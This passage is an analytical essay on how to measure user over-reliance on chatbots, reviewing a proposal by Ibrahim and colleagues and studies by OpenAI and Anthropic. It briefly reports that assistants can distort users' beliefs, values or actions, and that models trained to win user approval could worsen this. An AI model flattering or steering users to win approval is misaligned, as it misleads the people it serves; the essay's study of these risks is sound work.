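These arguments depend on how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use, which companies seldom report. Ibrahim and colleagues, one of whom is a researcher at OpenAI, argue that measuring and reducing over-reliance should be central to how companies develop and release language models. They had three models label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number of incidents that all three models attributed to over-reliance grew as AI spread. But the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so the count can't show how common over-reliance is.

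They explain that older measures don't suit chatbots, partly because users may accept only part of an answer and many questions have no agreed right answer. They suggest tracking how much of the assistant's text ends up in a person's work, whether people open sources, and how the influence of its suggestions changes over a conversation. They also want researchers to measure outcomes, days or weeks later if necessary. Timing matters because the man who took bromide, for example, might have reported in the first week that the advice was working, since he had cut out chloride as he intended.

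They suggest defining over-reliance by outcome, counting it whenever someone relies on a model and doesn't get the result they wanted. A weakness of this definition is that it would include a person who follows excellent advice but is unlucky, and miss one who follows terrible advice but gets a good result anyway.

Ibrahim and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal, including that there is little evidence of widespread harm. They reply that evidence is scarce partly because nobody has good ways to measure the harm, and that waiting for proof would be reckless when the harm may be a slow loss of skills. This is a good reason to measure over-reliance, but a weaker reason to slow everyone down with extra warnings or clicks before those measurements exist.

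Another objection is that better models will solve the problem. They reply that errors become harder to detect as models improve. That may be true, but the number of errors users miss can still fall. If errors drop from 10 in 100 answers to one, and users catch a tenth of them instead of half, they miss 0.9 errors per 100 answers instead of five. Better models would make things worse only if people also trusted them with much more serious decisions, which they may well do.

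Others think the solution lies in regulation and education, not in the design of assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues agree that both are necessary, but point out that regulators can't enforce rules about over-reliance without a way to detect it.

Developers have started to measure some of this. In March 2026, OpenAI released tests that check whether its models follow the Model Spec. The tests evaluate the model's answers, so users could still accept too many wrong answers from a model that passes. Anthropic has looked at users more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so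 a company that trains its models to win approval could make the problem worse.

Anthropic lists "reliance and dependency" among the factors that can amplify these harms, and distinguishes someone who asks "should I send this now?" from someone who delegates every decision. This distinction captures dependence better than over-reliance on wrong answers, because a user may ask for very little and still believe something false. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring such over-reliance through controlled studies with planted errors, and a developer could run one before changing the default length of its assistant's answers.
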